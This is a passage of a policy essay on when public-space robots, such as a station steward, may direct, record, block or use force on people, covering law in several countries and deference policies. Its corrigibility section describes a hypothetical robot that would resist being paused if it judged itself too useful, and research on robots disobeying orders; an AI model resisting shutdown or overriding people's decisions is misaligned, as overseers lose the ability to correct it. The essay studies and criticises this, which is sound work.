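The law is less clear when an officer in a control room speaks through a robot. A driver who ignores the message is arguably disobeying the officer. But a constable must be in uniform to direct pedestrians, presumably so that people can see whom they must obey, and pedestrians can't see the uniform of an officer in a control room.

A robot has a better chance of counting as a sign. The *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* defines a traffic sign as "any object or device (whether fixed or portable)" that conveys warnings, requirements or prohibitions to traffic, if the government has specified or authorised it. Ministers could therefore authorise a robot, or a robot could display a sign they have already approved. A driver who ignored it would be disobeying the sign, and anything the robot said would add no legal force. Courts presume that a traffic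 sign is lawful until someone proves otherwise, so a driver takes a risk by ignoring a robot's stop sign on the assumption that nobody approved it.

The British offence of ignoring a traffic sign applies only to people with vehicles. If a robot told British pedestrians to wait for the green light, as some Chinese robots do, it would usually be giving them good advice that they had no legal duty to follow.

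New York's law is broader. Justia's *Obedience to and Required Traffic-Control Devices* (2023) reproduces a section that requires every person to obey any official traffic-control device that applies to them, so pedestrians could also have to obey an authorised robot. The New York State Senate's *Obedience to police officers and flagpersons* (2014) covers lawful orders from police officers, flagpersons and any "other person duly empowered to regulate traffic". That last phrase can cover jobs the legislature didn't list, but only when a person does them.

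In California, it is an offence to "willfully" ignore a lawful order from a uniformed peace officer carrying out traffic duties, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). Someone who never heard the order hasn't committed this offence. British drivers have less protection, because neglecting a constable's direction is an offence even if it isn't wilful.

Some legal powers require both a person and a sign. Warwickshire County Council's *School crossing patrols* quotes the British rule that a patrol can make drivers stop only while wearing an approved uniform and showing a prescribed sign. A robot could wear the uniform and show the sign and still lack this power, because a patrol is a person appointed to the job.

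China's Road Traffic Safety Law, as amended in 2021, requires vehicles and pedestrians to follow traffic lights, signs, road markings and the directions of traffic police. Robots aren't on that list. But the Hangzhou robots gesture in time with the lights, so a rider who ignores a robot's raised arm will usually also be running a red light, which the police can penalise. If a faulty robot waved riders through a red light, its gesture probably wouldn't excuse them.

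Security cordons follow the same pattern. Under British national security law, a constable can order people out of a cordoned area. Anyone who disobeys without a reasonable excuse faces up to three months in prison, a fine or both. Once there is enough evidence of an excuse to raise the issue, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A robot could repeat a constable's order but couldn't give its own, because the law gives unmanned devices no powers. The law does allow a constable to order people not to send such a device into or near the cordoned area, and to have one removed from it.

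### At the station

The rules closest to the staircase case are the Strategic Rail Authority's *Railway Byelaws* (2005), which cover most of Britain's railways but not the London Underground. The government's page on the *Railway byelaws* lists amendments that took effect on 26 December 2025 and deal with matters such as electronic cigarettes and car parking. Passengers must still obey safety instructions from an "authorised person", or on an operator's notice, unless they have good cause not to.

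An authorised person is a constable, or anyone the railway operator employs or has otherwise authorised. They can instruct passengers in an emergency, or when they believe they should act in the interests of safety. If software alone decides to send a passenger back, no authorised person has formed that belief. If a member of staff looks at the landing through a camera and speaks through the robot, she has probably given a valid instruction. She would also have to produce identification if the passenger asked, perhaps by showing her staff card on the robot's screen.

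The robot's screen may also count as a notice. The byelaws define a notice only as one "given by or on behalf of an Operator", which doesn't exclude a robot's screen. But a court can't penalise a passenger for disobeying a notice unless someone proves that the operator displayed it. A spoken announcement is hard to describe as displayed, so the words on the robot's screen may bind passengers when the same words from its loudspeaker don't. If the robot turned its screen away to follow one passenger, the next passenger might have no displayed notice to obey.

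The wording on the screen matters most to the doctor. If it reads "For your safety, use the other stairs", it is a safety instruction, and she can disobey it with good cause. If it reads "No entry", a separate byelaw forbids passengers to go past it, with no exception for good cause. A prosecutor would be unlikely to pursue a doctor who was saving a life, but she shouldn't have to rely on that. The station can avoid the problem by displaying a safety instruction.

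The byelaws also protect anyone who acts on an authorised person's safety instructions. If a member of staff tells the doctor to go down, she commits no offence by going. The robot isn't an authorised person, so its permission wouldn't give her that protection. A quick call to staff therefore helps her legally as well as practically, though she shouldn't have to wait for an answer while her patient gets worse.

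A passenger who breaks the byelaws can be fined up to £1,000. An authorised person who reasonably believes that a passenger is breaking them can ask the passenger to leave and, if they refuse, remove them with reasonable force. The byelaws do not give these powers to machines, and they require the authorised person to explain in general terms what the passenger has done wrong before using either one.

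### On private ground

The owner of a shopping centre or office block can't create offences but can decide who may stay. A visitor has no legal duty to stand to the left just because the owner's robot tells them to, but the owner can ask them to leave if they refuse.

New York's penal law, as published by the State Senate, allows anyone to enter premises open to the public until they defy a lawful order to leave or stay out. The owner or "other authorized person" must have "personally communicated" that order to them. Someone who then knowingly stays is guilty of trespass, which FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Penal Law* (2026) classes as a violation.

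New York courts have treated the link to the owner as important. In *People v. Dailey*, as reported by Midpage, a deputy sheriff talked with people at a gathering on private land before arresting them. The prosecution argued that the deputy was authorised to pass on the owner's notice against trespass. The court rejected this argument because the deputy worked for the county and nobody had shown that the owner had told the defendants to leave. Since a real police officer couldn't withdraw the owner's permission, a robot that only looks like one can't either.

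The law is more likely to require a visitor to obey a robot that belongs to the property owner. When a guard speaks through the robot to a particular visitor, the guard has probably communicated the order personally. A recorded message that the robot plays to everyone within range probably doesn't count as personal communication. If the robot's software singles out a visitor and tells them to leave, a court would have to decide whether the owner had communicated anything to that visitor, a question the owner can avoid by sending a person instead.

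The consequences also vary from place to place. In England and Wales, staying on private land after the owner has told you to leave is usually a civil wrong, not a crime, so a shopping-centre robot that threatened ordinary visitors with prosecution for trespass would usually be misinforming them.

### Proposals for police robots

Legislators could give robots more power than they have now. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, helps with the question of whether they should by distinguishing rules that constrain the police, such as the need for a warrant, from rules that empower them. The constraints should generally apply to robots too, because an arbitrary search by a machine is just as harmful. The powers need a new justification before they are extended to robots. For example, American police officers may pat down a suspect during a stop to protect themselves from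 hidden weapons, but a robot's operator is not in danger.

They would ask whether society wants robots to do a job at all, whether robots need the same latitude as human officers, and whether the harms that existing rules address would still arise. On this approach, a robot that takes over an officer's post at a junction shouldn't automatically gain the power to give binding directions, but it should take on the officer's duties. If station staff have to identify themselves and explain what a passenger has done wrong, a robot in their place should do the same, even though it has none of their powers.

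Elizabeth Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016) is mainly about robots that can use force. Joh imagines a police vehicle that detains someone so that an officer miles away can question them. American courts make allowances for officers who make split-second decisions while fearing for their lives. A robot feels no fear, so Joh asks whether the law should permit it to use force in fewer situations. She supports a ban on robots that can decide for themselves to use a weapon, at least until there are policies on control, security and accountability. She also wants uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of local ones.

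Joh also warns that putting a human in charge may achieve little if that person can't tell how the robot reached its conclusion. The warning also applies to much milder machines. A staff member who approves a direction after seeing only the message "Passenger non-compliant" can't know that the stairs have emptied, so she needs to see the landing herself.

The Policing Project, an American organisation that works on police accountability, has published *Police Robots* as a template for regulation. *Accountability*, also by the Policing Project, proposes that human operators should decide how a police robot interacts with people, and that an audit log should automatically record their commands. Only humans should hold two-way conversations through a robot, and they should begin by identifying themselves and their agency. General announcements about an emergency or hazard are exempt.

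If these rules applied to the station, the robot could announce on its own that the stairs were closed, but a person would have to answer the doctor. This division makes sense when someone is always on call. When no one is, a strict ban would leave the robot unable to respond to a passenger in trouble, and even a robot that could only ask "Do you need help?" would be better than one that said nothing. The Hangzhou robots do not fit the proposal well, because they single out riders and reprimand them without an operator deciding that they should.

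The Policing Project's *Force* calls for a moratorium on using police robots for force, including to threaten someone physically. Under the proposal, police robots also shouldn't deliberately touch people without consent or obstruct their movement, except to protect them in a search and rescue operation or to keep them away from a hazard. A crush on a landing might well be a hazard, so the proposal leaves open whether a police robot could block the stairs. The proposal isn't binding law, and Isaacs and colleagues found very little American regulation of police robots on the ground.

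### What European law asks of the robot

EU law puts duties on those who make and use such robots, not on the people the robots address. Under the AI Act, people must be able to tell that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Some systems that the law authorises for detecting or preventing crime are exempt from this rule. Passengers can see that a steward robot is a machine, but they may not know whether software or a member of staff is speaking through it, so the robot should tell them.

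Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A robot's false threat would probably not meet that test if it sent a commuter on a short detour, but it might if it turned a doctor away from a dying patient.

The Act imposes stricter duties, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, on high-risk systems. These include systems for certain law enforcement uses, such as evaluating evidence, but a robot isn't high-risk merely because the police own it. The EU has postponed the duties for law enforcement systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

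The new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to deal with the risk that a machine will hit people who share its space, and with the psychological stress that interacting with it may cause. A manufacturer that designs a robot to loom over passengers will therefore have to consider the stress this might cause them, as well as the risk of knocking them down.

### What a robot can truthfully tell someone about penalties

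Suppose the man on the stairs asks, "Do I have to do what you say?" At a British mainline station with a safety notice on display, a robot could honestly answer, "You don't have to do it just because I say so, but the station has closed these stairs, and ignoring the notice without good cause can be an offence." If staff can see the stairs, the robot could tell him that too, and it could offer to call someone.

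A robot shouldn't tell a person who refuses its directions that he will be fined. Somebody would first have to identify him, decide to prosecute and prove the case, and he might have good cause for refusing. The Hangzhou robots could truthfully warn a rider that a recording will go to the police after the third reminder, but not that a penalty will follow, because a human reviews the file and decides whether to impose one.

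A false threat of punishment works best on people who are anxious to obey the law, including those the robot has admonished by mistake. It could also make the doctor hesitate, even though the law would probably excuse her. And it presents the station's wishes as law, though only a legislature, or a body it has empowered, can decide what people may be punished for. A station manager might defend the threat as a way to keep people off a dangerous staircase. But even if it turned back a few more people today, passengers who later learned that it was empty would have less reason to believe the robot's true warnings.

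A language model in the robot should not improvise statements about the law, because small legal differences can make them false. For example, "You must obey this signal" could be true for a pedestrian facing an authorised device in New York but false for one at a British crossing. Someone who knows the local rules should write what the robot says about penalties and check it again whenever the station moves the robot or the law changes. If nobody has done that, the robot can tell people about the crowd instead of penalties.

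## How far a robot may go after a refusal

The man who objects to taking orders from a machine has heard why the stairs are closed and what the law requires, but he keeps walking. Unlike station staff, the robot has no legal power to remove him. It could still film him, follow him or park in front of him, and the station must decide in advance which of these to allow.

### Ten steps in order of pressure

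| Step | What it adds | What it costs the person | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the direction | A second chance to hear it | A few seconds and some irritation | Any doubt that they heard |
| Explain | A reason they can judge | A few seconds | Almost any refusal |
| Offer another way | A route to the same place | Perhaps a detour | An alternative they can really use |
| Tell bystanders | Help, or social pressure | Nothing if the message is about the danger, embarrassment if it is about them | Danger to the bystanders, or a need for their help |
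| Call a human | Judgement, and someone who can answer for the decision | A wait, and perhaps fear of trouble | Any refusal that matters and that talking hasn't settled |
| Record or identify | Evidence for a later decision | Privacy, and possibly a penalty | A serious breach, a human review and a chance to contest it |
| Follow | Continued sight of the person | Unease and unwanted attention | A danger that moves with them, until staff arrive |
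| Stand in the way | A few seconds' delay | Freedom to move, and the risk of a fall | Imminent serious injury, with room to stop safely |
| Touch | A physical hold | Control over their own body, and the risk of injury | Imminent danger to life, and proof that the robot can do it safely |
| Use force | Perhaps an end to resistance | Pain, injury or worse | A threat to life that nothing milder can stop, and a human's decision |

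The order is approximate, because the pressure also depends on how the robot takes each step. A robot that shouted the same sentence ten times would put more pressure on someone than a robot that quietly called a member of staff. The queue robot in Japan stopped after three polite attempts.

Explaining a direction or offering an alternative isn't escalation, unless the explanation contains a threat. Both give the person something useful, so they are usually worth trying before the robot repeats the direction.

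A robot that calls a human after a refusal should call the least intimidating person who can decide what happens next. In Chengdu, robots patrol alongside human police in a square with up to 100,000 visitors a day, and send live footage and alerts to command centres to help officers nearby, according to Xinhua's *Robocops hit Chinese city streets* (2025). This may bring an officer quickly, but a passenger who has walked past a closure notice rarely needs one.

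When a robot follows someone, everyone nearby can see that it has singled them out, and the person can't know when it will stop. Following makes sense if a confused passenger is wandering through the station and staff need to find him, but it achieves nothing if a commuter is already on the closed stairs.

### Recording and shaming

A recording can put more pressure on someone than an outstretched arm, even though an operator may think a camera is harmless because it touches nobody. The arm delays the person for a few seconds, but the recording can lead to a fine weeks later, when they no longer remember what happened well enough to explain themselves.

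Escalation begins when the system picks out someone who has refused, links the footage to their name or face, or sends it to somebody who can penalise them. Filming alone doesn't count, because many robots film all the time. In Hangzhou, escalation happens after the third reminder. The Citizen's *China deploys robots to help police control traffic* reports that an executive at SUPCON, which makes the robots, said the aim was to replace punishment with a timely reminder. But a rider who ends up in a police file after three reminders may still be punished.

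This burden also falls on people whom the robot has warned by mistake. Even if 95% of a robot's first warnings are right, innocent people can make up about 30% of those who still seem to be refusing after three reminders, as in the earlier example. A human reviewer can throw out their files, but only if there is time to read them. The Hangzhou robots averaged one reminder every 1 minute and 43 seconds on duty, according to People's Daily, and worked eight to nine hours a day, according to The Next Web. That is about 300 reminders a day for each robot. If one in twenty reminders led to a file, the 15 robots would send the reviewers more than 200 files a day.

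A robot can punish someone by announcing their refusal over a loudspeaker. If it says, "The man in the green coat is ignoring a safety notice," bystanders learn nothing they need to know for their own safety. If the man then complies, it is to escape their stares. The announcement may also encourage a stranger to grab him, which the robot can't prevent. The robot can ask the same bystanders for help without exposing anyone by saying, "The platform is full, please keep back from the stairs."

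One test for pressure is whether the robot's action could persuade a man who didn't care at all about the crowd below. A picture of the landing couldn't, but a police file or a public scolding could, because it gives him a reason to obey that has nothing to do with the stairs. The station should therefore have to justify recording or shaming him, just as it would have to justify blocking his path.

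Recordings can also protect passengers by showing that the robot was wrong. For that purpose the station can keep footage of what the robot did without identifying the people who refused, and delete it after a short time if nobody complains.

### Necessity and proportionality

Police officers face the same question of when they may move to a harsher step. The UN Human Rights Office's *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* calls the UN's 1990 Basic Principles the leading instrument on when police may use force and firearms. Under these principles, necessity means that officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and may use force only when those means have failed or are "without any promise of achieving the intended result". Proportionality means that the force must also fit the seriousness of the offence and the officer's legitimate aim.

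The Basic Principles apply to officials with police powers, which station guards usually lack. But the British rule that staff may use only reasonable force involves much the same two questions, and a station can also ask them about milder steps such as recording.

Whether a further step is necessary depends on the purpose of the direction. The station closed the stairs to prevent a crush, so if the landing has cleared, no further step is necessary, even if the man has plainly refused. If the landing is still full, the station should use the mildest step that has a real chance of working. The words "without any promise" also mean that a robot doesn't have to try every step in turn, such as repeating a direction three times to someone who is about to step in front of a train.

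An action can be necessary and still do more harm than it prevents. Suppose that each extra passenger on the stairs adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody below gets hurt, and that a robot rolling into people's paths makes 1 in 200 of them fall. If the robot blocked 1,000 passengers, it would prevent about one injury and cause about five falls. Blocking them would be disproportionate even if they had all ignored a good explanation.

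### Should a robot's limits be stricter than a guard's?

Much of the force that the law allows a guard to use is for self-defence. A robot has no life to defend, so it should never strike back. If someone hits it, it should back away and leave the operator to claim for the damage. This reasoning doesn't apply to defending other people, because a passenger about to fall onto the track is in the same danger whether a guard or a robot is beside him.

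The risk of misreading people matters more widely, since a step is only necessary if the robot has the facts right. The cleaning robots at the European airport failed to respond when people made room for them. A robot that pushed people and had the same fault would keep pushing someone who had already given in. TechSpot raises a similar doubt about military robots, which may not recognise that someone is surrendering. Robots may one day misread people less often than guards do, but a fault in shared software can affect every robot that runs it at once, not just one station as a guard's bad habit would. An operator who wants looser limits should first have to measure the robot's errors at each step.

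A robot also can't be held accountable for an injury. This supports a rule that it may use force only when an identifiable person has decided that it should. The same argument doesn't support a ban on remotely controlled force, because the operator can explain her decision and lose her job over it, though she may see only what the robot's camera shows her.

There is less evidence that a robot's presence provokes people. The people who imagined a robot taking the lift after they had refused felt strong reactance, but they might have been just as angry with a human who pushed in. Many visitors to the Japanese queue expected a robot's admonishment to be easier to accept than a person's, and kicking a robot doesn't hurt a guard. A station should test whether its robots provoke people, but the risk of provocation isn't a strong reason for a permanent limit.

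Supporters of firmer robots can reply that people will ignore a robot that always yields, and that others may get hurt as a result. If a commuter walks past the steward robot on Monday and nothing happens, he and everyone who saw him are more likely to walk past it on Tuesday. The passengers who obey then take a longer route, but the stairs are still dangerous.

This is a good reason not to leave the stairs to a robot alone. If a station can't tolerate as many people walking past as the robots in Sydney had, it needs a human steward, or a gate with someone beside it who can let the doctor through. If the robot were allowed to push people, passengers would bear the risk of not having a member of staff there. A robot that steps aside can still warn the people behind the man as he goes down, and ask staff to close the entrance that leads to the stairs.

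The argument for letting a robot override a refusal is much stronger when someone is seconds from death and no human can reach them. A robot that had to yield even then would let the person die to protect their freedom to keep walking.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a football crowd is leaving through a station hall and a jammed shutter is blocking the exit. People at the back can't see the shutter, so they keep coming. A robot beside it tells everyone to stop. Hardly anyone does, but few people are refusing, because those at the front can't stop against the push from behind and those at the back can't hear the robot.

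Parking across the hall would fail both requirements. The robot could not realistically hold back hundreds of people, and anyone who fell over it could bring down others. It should move out of the way and address the back of the crowd, through the station's loudspeakers if possible, and name an exit. It must check that exit just beforehand, because people may follow a robot that is wrong, as they did in the staged fire. The robot can also ask people to pass the message back, which gets bystanders to help without shaming anyone.

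The best place to relieve the pressure is the entrance to the hall. If 60 people a minute come in and staff need three minutes to free the shutter, 180 more will join the back of the crowd. A second robot that persuaded 60% of them to wait outside would cut that to 72. People at the entrance still have room to stop, so closing a door in front of them could be proportionate, as long as it doesn't trap anyone inside.

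In the next case, a man six metres from the platform edge is walking towards a live railway track. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, he will reach the edge in a little over four seconds. The robot can't tell whether he is absorbed in his phone, confused, drunk, a track worker or intending to die. It should shout "Stop!", flash a light and, at the same time, alert the control room so that staff can halt the trains and cut the power. That delays other passengers but puts no pressure on the man.

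If a man refuses to stop and keeps walking toward the platform edge, the robot may stand in his way. He could die, and nothing milder is likely to work in the time left. If he turns out to be a track worker, he loses only a moment. The robot should block him well back, because a collision near the edge could cause the fall the robot is trying to prevent.

The operator should not let the robot grab him until trials have shown that it can hold a struggling adult safely, because an untested robot might drag him over the edge. A human steward probably would grab him, and a robot could too if necessity and proportionality were the only tests. If he may be thinking of ending his life, the robot should speak calmly, tell him that help is coming and put him in touch with a person at once. It shouldn't threaten him or announce to others on the platform what he is doing.

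In the last case, a woman sits down in the station hall with a banner about fares. Passengers can easily walk round her. The robot asks her to leave, and she politely says she is staying. Although her refusal is completely clear, the robot can only explain what the station wants, suggest another spot and call the manager.

Nobody is in danger when the protester refuses, so there is time for a person to come, and force by the robot can't be necessary. Under the Basic Principles, even police dispersing an unlawful but non-violent assembly must avoid force or, where that isn't practicable, keep it to the minimum. Recording the protester is also more serious than recording a passenger who ignores a closure on the stairs, because it creates a record of her politics and people who see the robot filming her may decide not to join her.

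If she sits in front of a fire exit instead, she puts others at risk and somebody may have to move her. A person should still do this, because a person can talk to her first, take care not to injure her, and be held responsible if they do. Meanwhile, the robot can tell passengers where the other exits are.

### Limits that exist, and machines that go further

Hangzhou's traffic robots can only record and report. The Next Web notes that this limit is part of their design and not left to the robot's discretion. The robots also carry no gun, so arming them would take more than a change in policy or software.

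San Francisco set limits on its police robots through a policy that it reversed within a week. A new state law required California police to list certain equipment and seek approval for its use. Symon (2022) quotes a draft policy that allowed San Francisco's police to use their robots for purposes including "criminal apprehensions". The police had no plans to fit the robots with guns but wanted to be able to attach explosives when lives were at risk. On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three. The police chief called deadly use "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022).

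American police had already used robots this way a few times, according to *Police can now legally use killer robots* (Har and Lauer, 2022). In the best-known case, Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives in 2016 to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

After protests, the San Francisco board voted on 6 December to ban the deadly use of robots for the time being. One supervisor, Gordon Mar, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* says the ban passed eight votes to three, with five supervisors changing sides, while Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan* (2022) describes a unanimous vote. The eight-to-three vote may have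 been on the ban itself and the unanimous vote on the whole equipment policy that contained it.

The board also sent the question back to a committee, so it could still allow deadly robots in limited cases. Police could go on using robots to inspect dangerous scenes. In nearby Oakland, the police had wanted to arm robots with shotguns but chose pepper spray instead after public opposition. None of these proposals was about people who merely ignore a direction, but it is much easier to imagine a robot using pepper spray than a shotgun on someone who won't move.

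Some robot makers restrict how customers use their robots. Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the robot dog Spot, forbids buyers from using it to harm or intimidate people. That ban could even cover a robot that looms over a passenger. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies, including China's Unitree, pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. But a maker may learn of a breach only after it has happened, and someone who buys a robot second-hand may never have agreed to the maker's terms.

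Other companies are building robots for physical confrontation. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, NEXWISE showed a robot dog that can fire a restraining net at someone five to ten metres away. According to People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026), the dog is meant to identify the target while a human controls the launcher remotely and security staff deal with the person on the spot. The company proposes the system for schools, hospitals and police work. It says the net restrains people safely, but a net could easily cause a fall on a staircase. The Basic Principles call for careful evaluation of such weapons to protect people who aren't involved.

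The state-owned defence company NORINCO showed a humanoid called Fuxi at the same event. The company's account, in People's Daily Online's *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026), covers sentry duty, patrols and identifying people, but not crowd control. The robots appeared with shields and batons, according to Finance.ua's *Гуманоїдні роботи для протидії масовим заворушенням* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo. They can push people back with a shield, and their developers trained them on data about how armed police move. Fuxi is still in testing, and the demonstrations don't show that it can decide for itself to use force.

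An operator can control Fuxi remotely, so, as the Reuters journalist Baptista explains, the robot doesn't have to make every decision itself. Remote control makes it clearer who is responsible for a push, but the push could still be unsafe in a dense crowd, where the people nearest the shield may be unable to move back.

Fuxi isn't the only such machine. Global Times reported on a riot-control robot dog at a Chinese police equipment expo in 2025. eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous 'Spherical' Robot Police Unit in Cities* describes footage of a ball-shaped robot chasing suspects and knocking them down. The robot can travel at 35 kilometres per hour. The footage may be a demonstration, but knocking a person down is a use of force even if the robot carries no weapon.

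### A robot against an attacker

The case for robot escalation is strongest when someone is trying to kill people. McClurg and Wagner (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, tested whether a robot could slow such an attacker. They asked 150 participants to play a shooter for five minutes in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the site of a 1999 massacre, and to shoot as many simulated students and staff as possible. All the participants were men because nearly all school shooters are male.

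Thirty participants met no robot. The other 120 faced two robots, one on each floor, that could move 30% faster than the participant walked. A "passive" robot followed at a distance of five metres, while an "aggressive" one raced to where a model predicted the participant would be five seconds later. Some robots gave no other signals, some added flashing lights and a siren, and the most disruptive also released a puff of smoke every second. The researchers didn't test passive robots without smoke, because participants in pilot studies had rarely noticed them.

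| Robot | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, presence alone | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Passive, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The aggressive robot with smoke reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot. The smoke seems to account for most of that reduction. Adding it to an aggressive robot that already had lights and a siren cut the number of victims by 35.6%, which was statistically significant. Adding lights and a siren to a robot that was merely present cut the number by only 8.9%, which could easily be due to chance. With smoke, the aggressive robot did better than the passive one, but that difference wasn't significant either. The experiment is therefore better evidence for blocking an attacker's view than for blocking his path.

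The simulation also made the robots' job easier, because they always knew where the participant was and their sensors and motors never failed. McClurg and Wagner acknowledge that a real attacker might learn to ignore the robot or destroy it, and they have yet to study whether smoke would slow people who are trying to escape. At one point they describe the group without a robot as coming from an earlier study. If so, participants weren't randomly assigned to the groups with and without a robot, and other differences between those groups could have affected the result.

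Smoke and a siren would easily satisfy necessity and proportionality against a real gunman if they saved lives, but it is hard to be sure that there is a gunman. McClurg and Wagner imagine that a school alarm or local emergency staff would activate robots already in the building for another job, such as cleaning. They cite 1,244 school shootings in the United States from 2021 to 2024, or about 311 a year. The country has roughly 130,000 schools, so an average school would have one shooting about every 400 years. If each school's system went off by mistake once a year, its robots would fill a corridor with smoke about 400 times for every real shooting.

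## How to write a rule for giving way

Nobody at the station has time to settle each refusal as it happens, so the programmers have to turn these judgements into a rule that the robot can apply within seconds. This rule, called a deference policy, sets when the robot repeats, changes or drops a direction, and when it hands a refusal to a human.

### Giving way, obeying and accepting shutdown

Suppose the man who objects to taking orders from a machine says, "Get out of my way and open these stairs." The robot should move, because it has no good reason to stand in his path, and it should keep warning everybody else. It shouldn't reopen the stairs, because the station manager closed them and a passenger can't overrule her. Giving way to him is different from obeying him, since an obedient robot would reopen the stairs for the first person who asked.

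A rule that a robot must accept shutdown covers how it responds to its operator, but not how it treats passengers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates five conditions for a system that people can reliably correct. The system must shut down when asked, never stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and never try to get the button pressed. Any successors it builds must also accept shutdown, and it must otherwise carry out its task. A steward robot could meet all five conditions and still follow passengers around the station and scold them until somebody switched it off.

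Some designs make shutdown conditional. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) works out how a robot would behave if its goal were to preserve people's power to reach their own goals. The robot would probably let people pause it, unless it calculated that a pause would take too much of that power from those who relied on it. That exception would be dangerous at the top of a staircase, because a robot that overestimated its own usefulness could keep running when staff wanted it off. The manager's switch should therefore work regardless of what the robot calculates.

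The same analysis predicts that such a robot would commit in advance to certain reactions, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. This is a good reason for a station to publish its deference policy. A passenger who knows the robot will explain itself once and then call staff has less reason to fear it.

### What carries over from robots that take orders

Most research on when robots should defer is about people giving orders to robots, whereas the robot on the staircase is directing people. Some of the results still apply, because in both cases the robot has to choose between following a person's decision and acting on its own estimate of what would be best.

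*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot has to infer the person's preferences from their orders. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot does what the person ordered, and the "autonomy advantage" as the extra value the robot gains, on average, compared with always following orders. A robot can therefore have an autonomy advantage only if it sometimes disobeys. With a correct model of the person, the best robot never does worse than an obedient one, and it does better whenever the person makes mistakes.

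The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, such a robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations disobeyed less than it would have with the true model, but still did better than the obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

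A doctor on her way to a patient may refuse when a steward robot tells her to turn back. If the robot's model includes only crowding and walking distance, it will treat her refusal as a mistake and assign a high probability to the claim that she should turn back. The model should therefore include many possible reasons for refusing, even ones that rarely apply.

Milli and colleagues also show how a robot can detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys orders for a trial period and checks how often its own estimate would have led it to do the same. If it would often have disobeyed even the first order, the model is probably wrong, and the robot should keep obeying. Refusals can also be a sign that the model is missing something. If six of the last ten passengers turn back from the other staircase, it may be locked or full of smoke, and the robot should ask staff to look before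 sending anyone else there.

Milli's model assumes that the person and the robot want the same thing, so deferring to the person serves their interests. That assumption does not hold for the steward robot, because a commuter who walks past it may be serving his own interests at the expense of the people on the landing. His refusal is good evidence of what he wants but weak evidence that the stairs are safe. Erring on the side of the person therefore makes most sense when the risk falls mainly on that person, as when a robot tells a cyclist to wear a helmet.

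In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine must give reasons for refusing an order, and that whether a user may overrule it should depend on those reasons. The user may insist on an order that endangers only themselves, but not on one that endangers other people nearby, because those people haven't agreed to the risk.

The same distinction separates the helmet from the staircase, but it can't justify forcing anyone to comply. A steward robot that won't accept a passenger's refusal needs its own justification because it has to do something to the passenger, whereas a machine can refuse a dangerous order by doing nothing.

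Slavkovik and colleagues are not quite consistent about when users may overrule a robot that is protecting them. Their table lets users overrule refusals that protect only the user, but they write that a blind person should have no power to overrule a robot guide dog that refuses to cross on a green light because a driver is running the red. The owner can't see the car, and people can only accept a risk they know about. A passenger who can't see the crush around the corner is in the same position, so the robot should show it to them before treating their refusal as an informed choice.

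### Five states for the steward robot

A state machine is a simple way to write the policy. It lists the states the robot can be in and what moves it from one to another. The robot keeps a separate state for each passenger it addresses.

| State | What the robot does | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Says that the stairs are closed and why, and points to the other stairs | The person turns back: stand down. The person keeps coming: check |
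| Check | Looks at the landing again and estimates whether the person could hear | The landing is clear: stand down and ask staff to reopen the stairs. The person probably didn't hear: direct again, with a light and a gesture. Otherwise: explain |
| Explain | Shows a picture of the landing, asks whether the person needs help and waits for an answer | The person turns back: stand down. The person still refuses: hand over |
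| Hand over | Moves aside and calls staff, with a live view of the stairs | Staff decide: do what they say. Nobody answers in ten seconds: stand down |
| Stand down | Stops addressing this person and keeps out of the way | Staff give a new instruction about this person |

When someone gives an urgent reason, the robot goes straight to the handover from any state. When the doctor calls out that someone has collapsed, the robot moves aside and tells staff that she is on her way down, and she doesn't have to wait for their answer. The robot also goes straight to the handover for the father looking for his daughter, but it asks him to stay so that staff can search with him. With the man who objects to taking orders from a machine, the robot may go through every state.

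Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers ten metres in about seven seconds, so a robot that first speaks when a passenger is ten metres from the top step has time only to make one short announcement, check the landing and give one explanation. If it repeated itself three times, it would have no time left to explain.

The policy also needs a cap on attempts. The check can send the robot back to directing, so if trains kept drowning it out, it could repeat its directions forever. The robot should count what it has said to each person. After two announcements and one explanation, it may only hand over or stand down. The traffic robot in Handan has no cap and talks until the person complies.

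### When nobody answers

Most of the difficulty in a handover comes when no human answers. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how this can happen to a large fleet at once. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests for confirmation piled up. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

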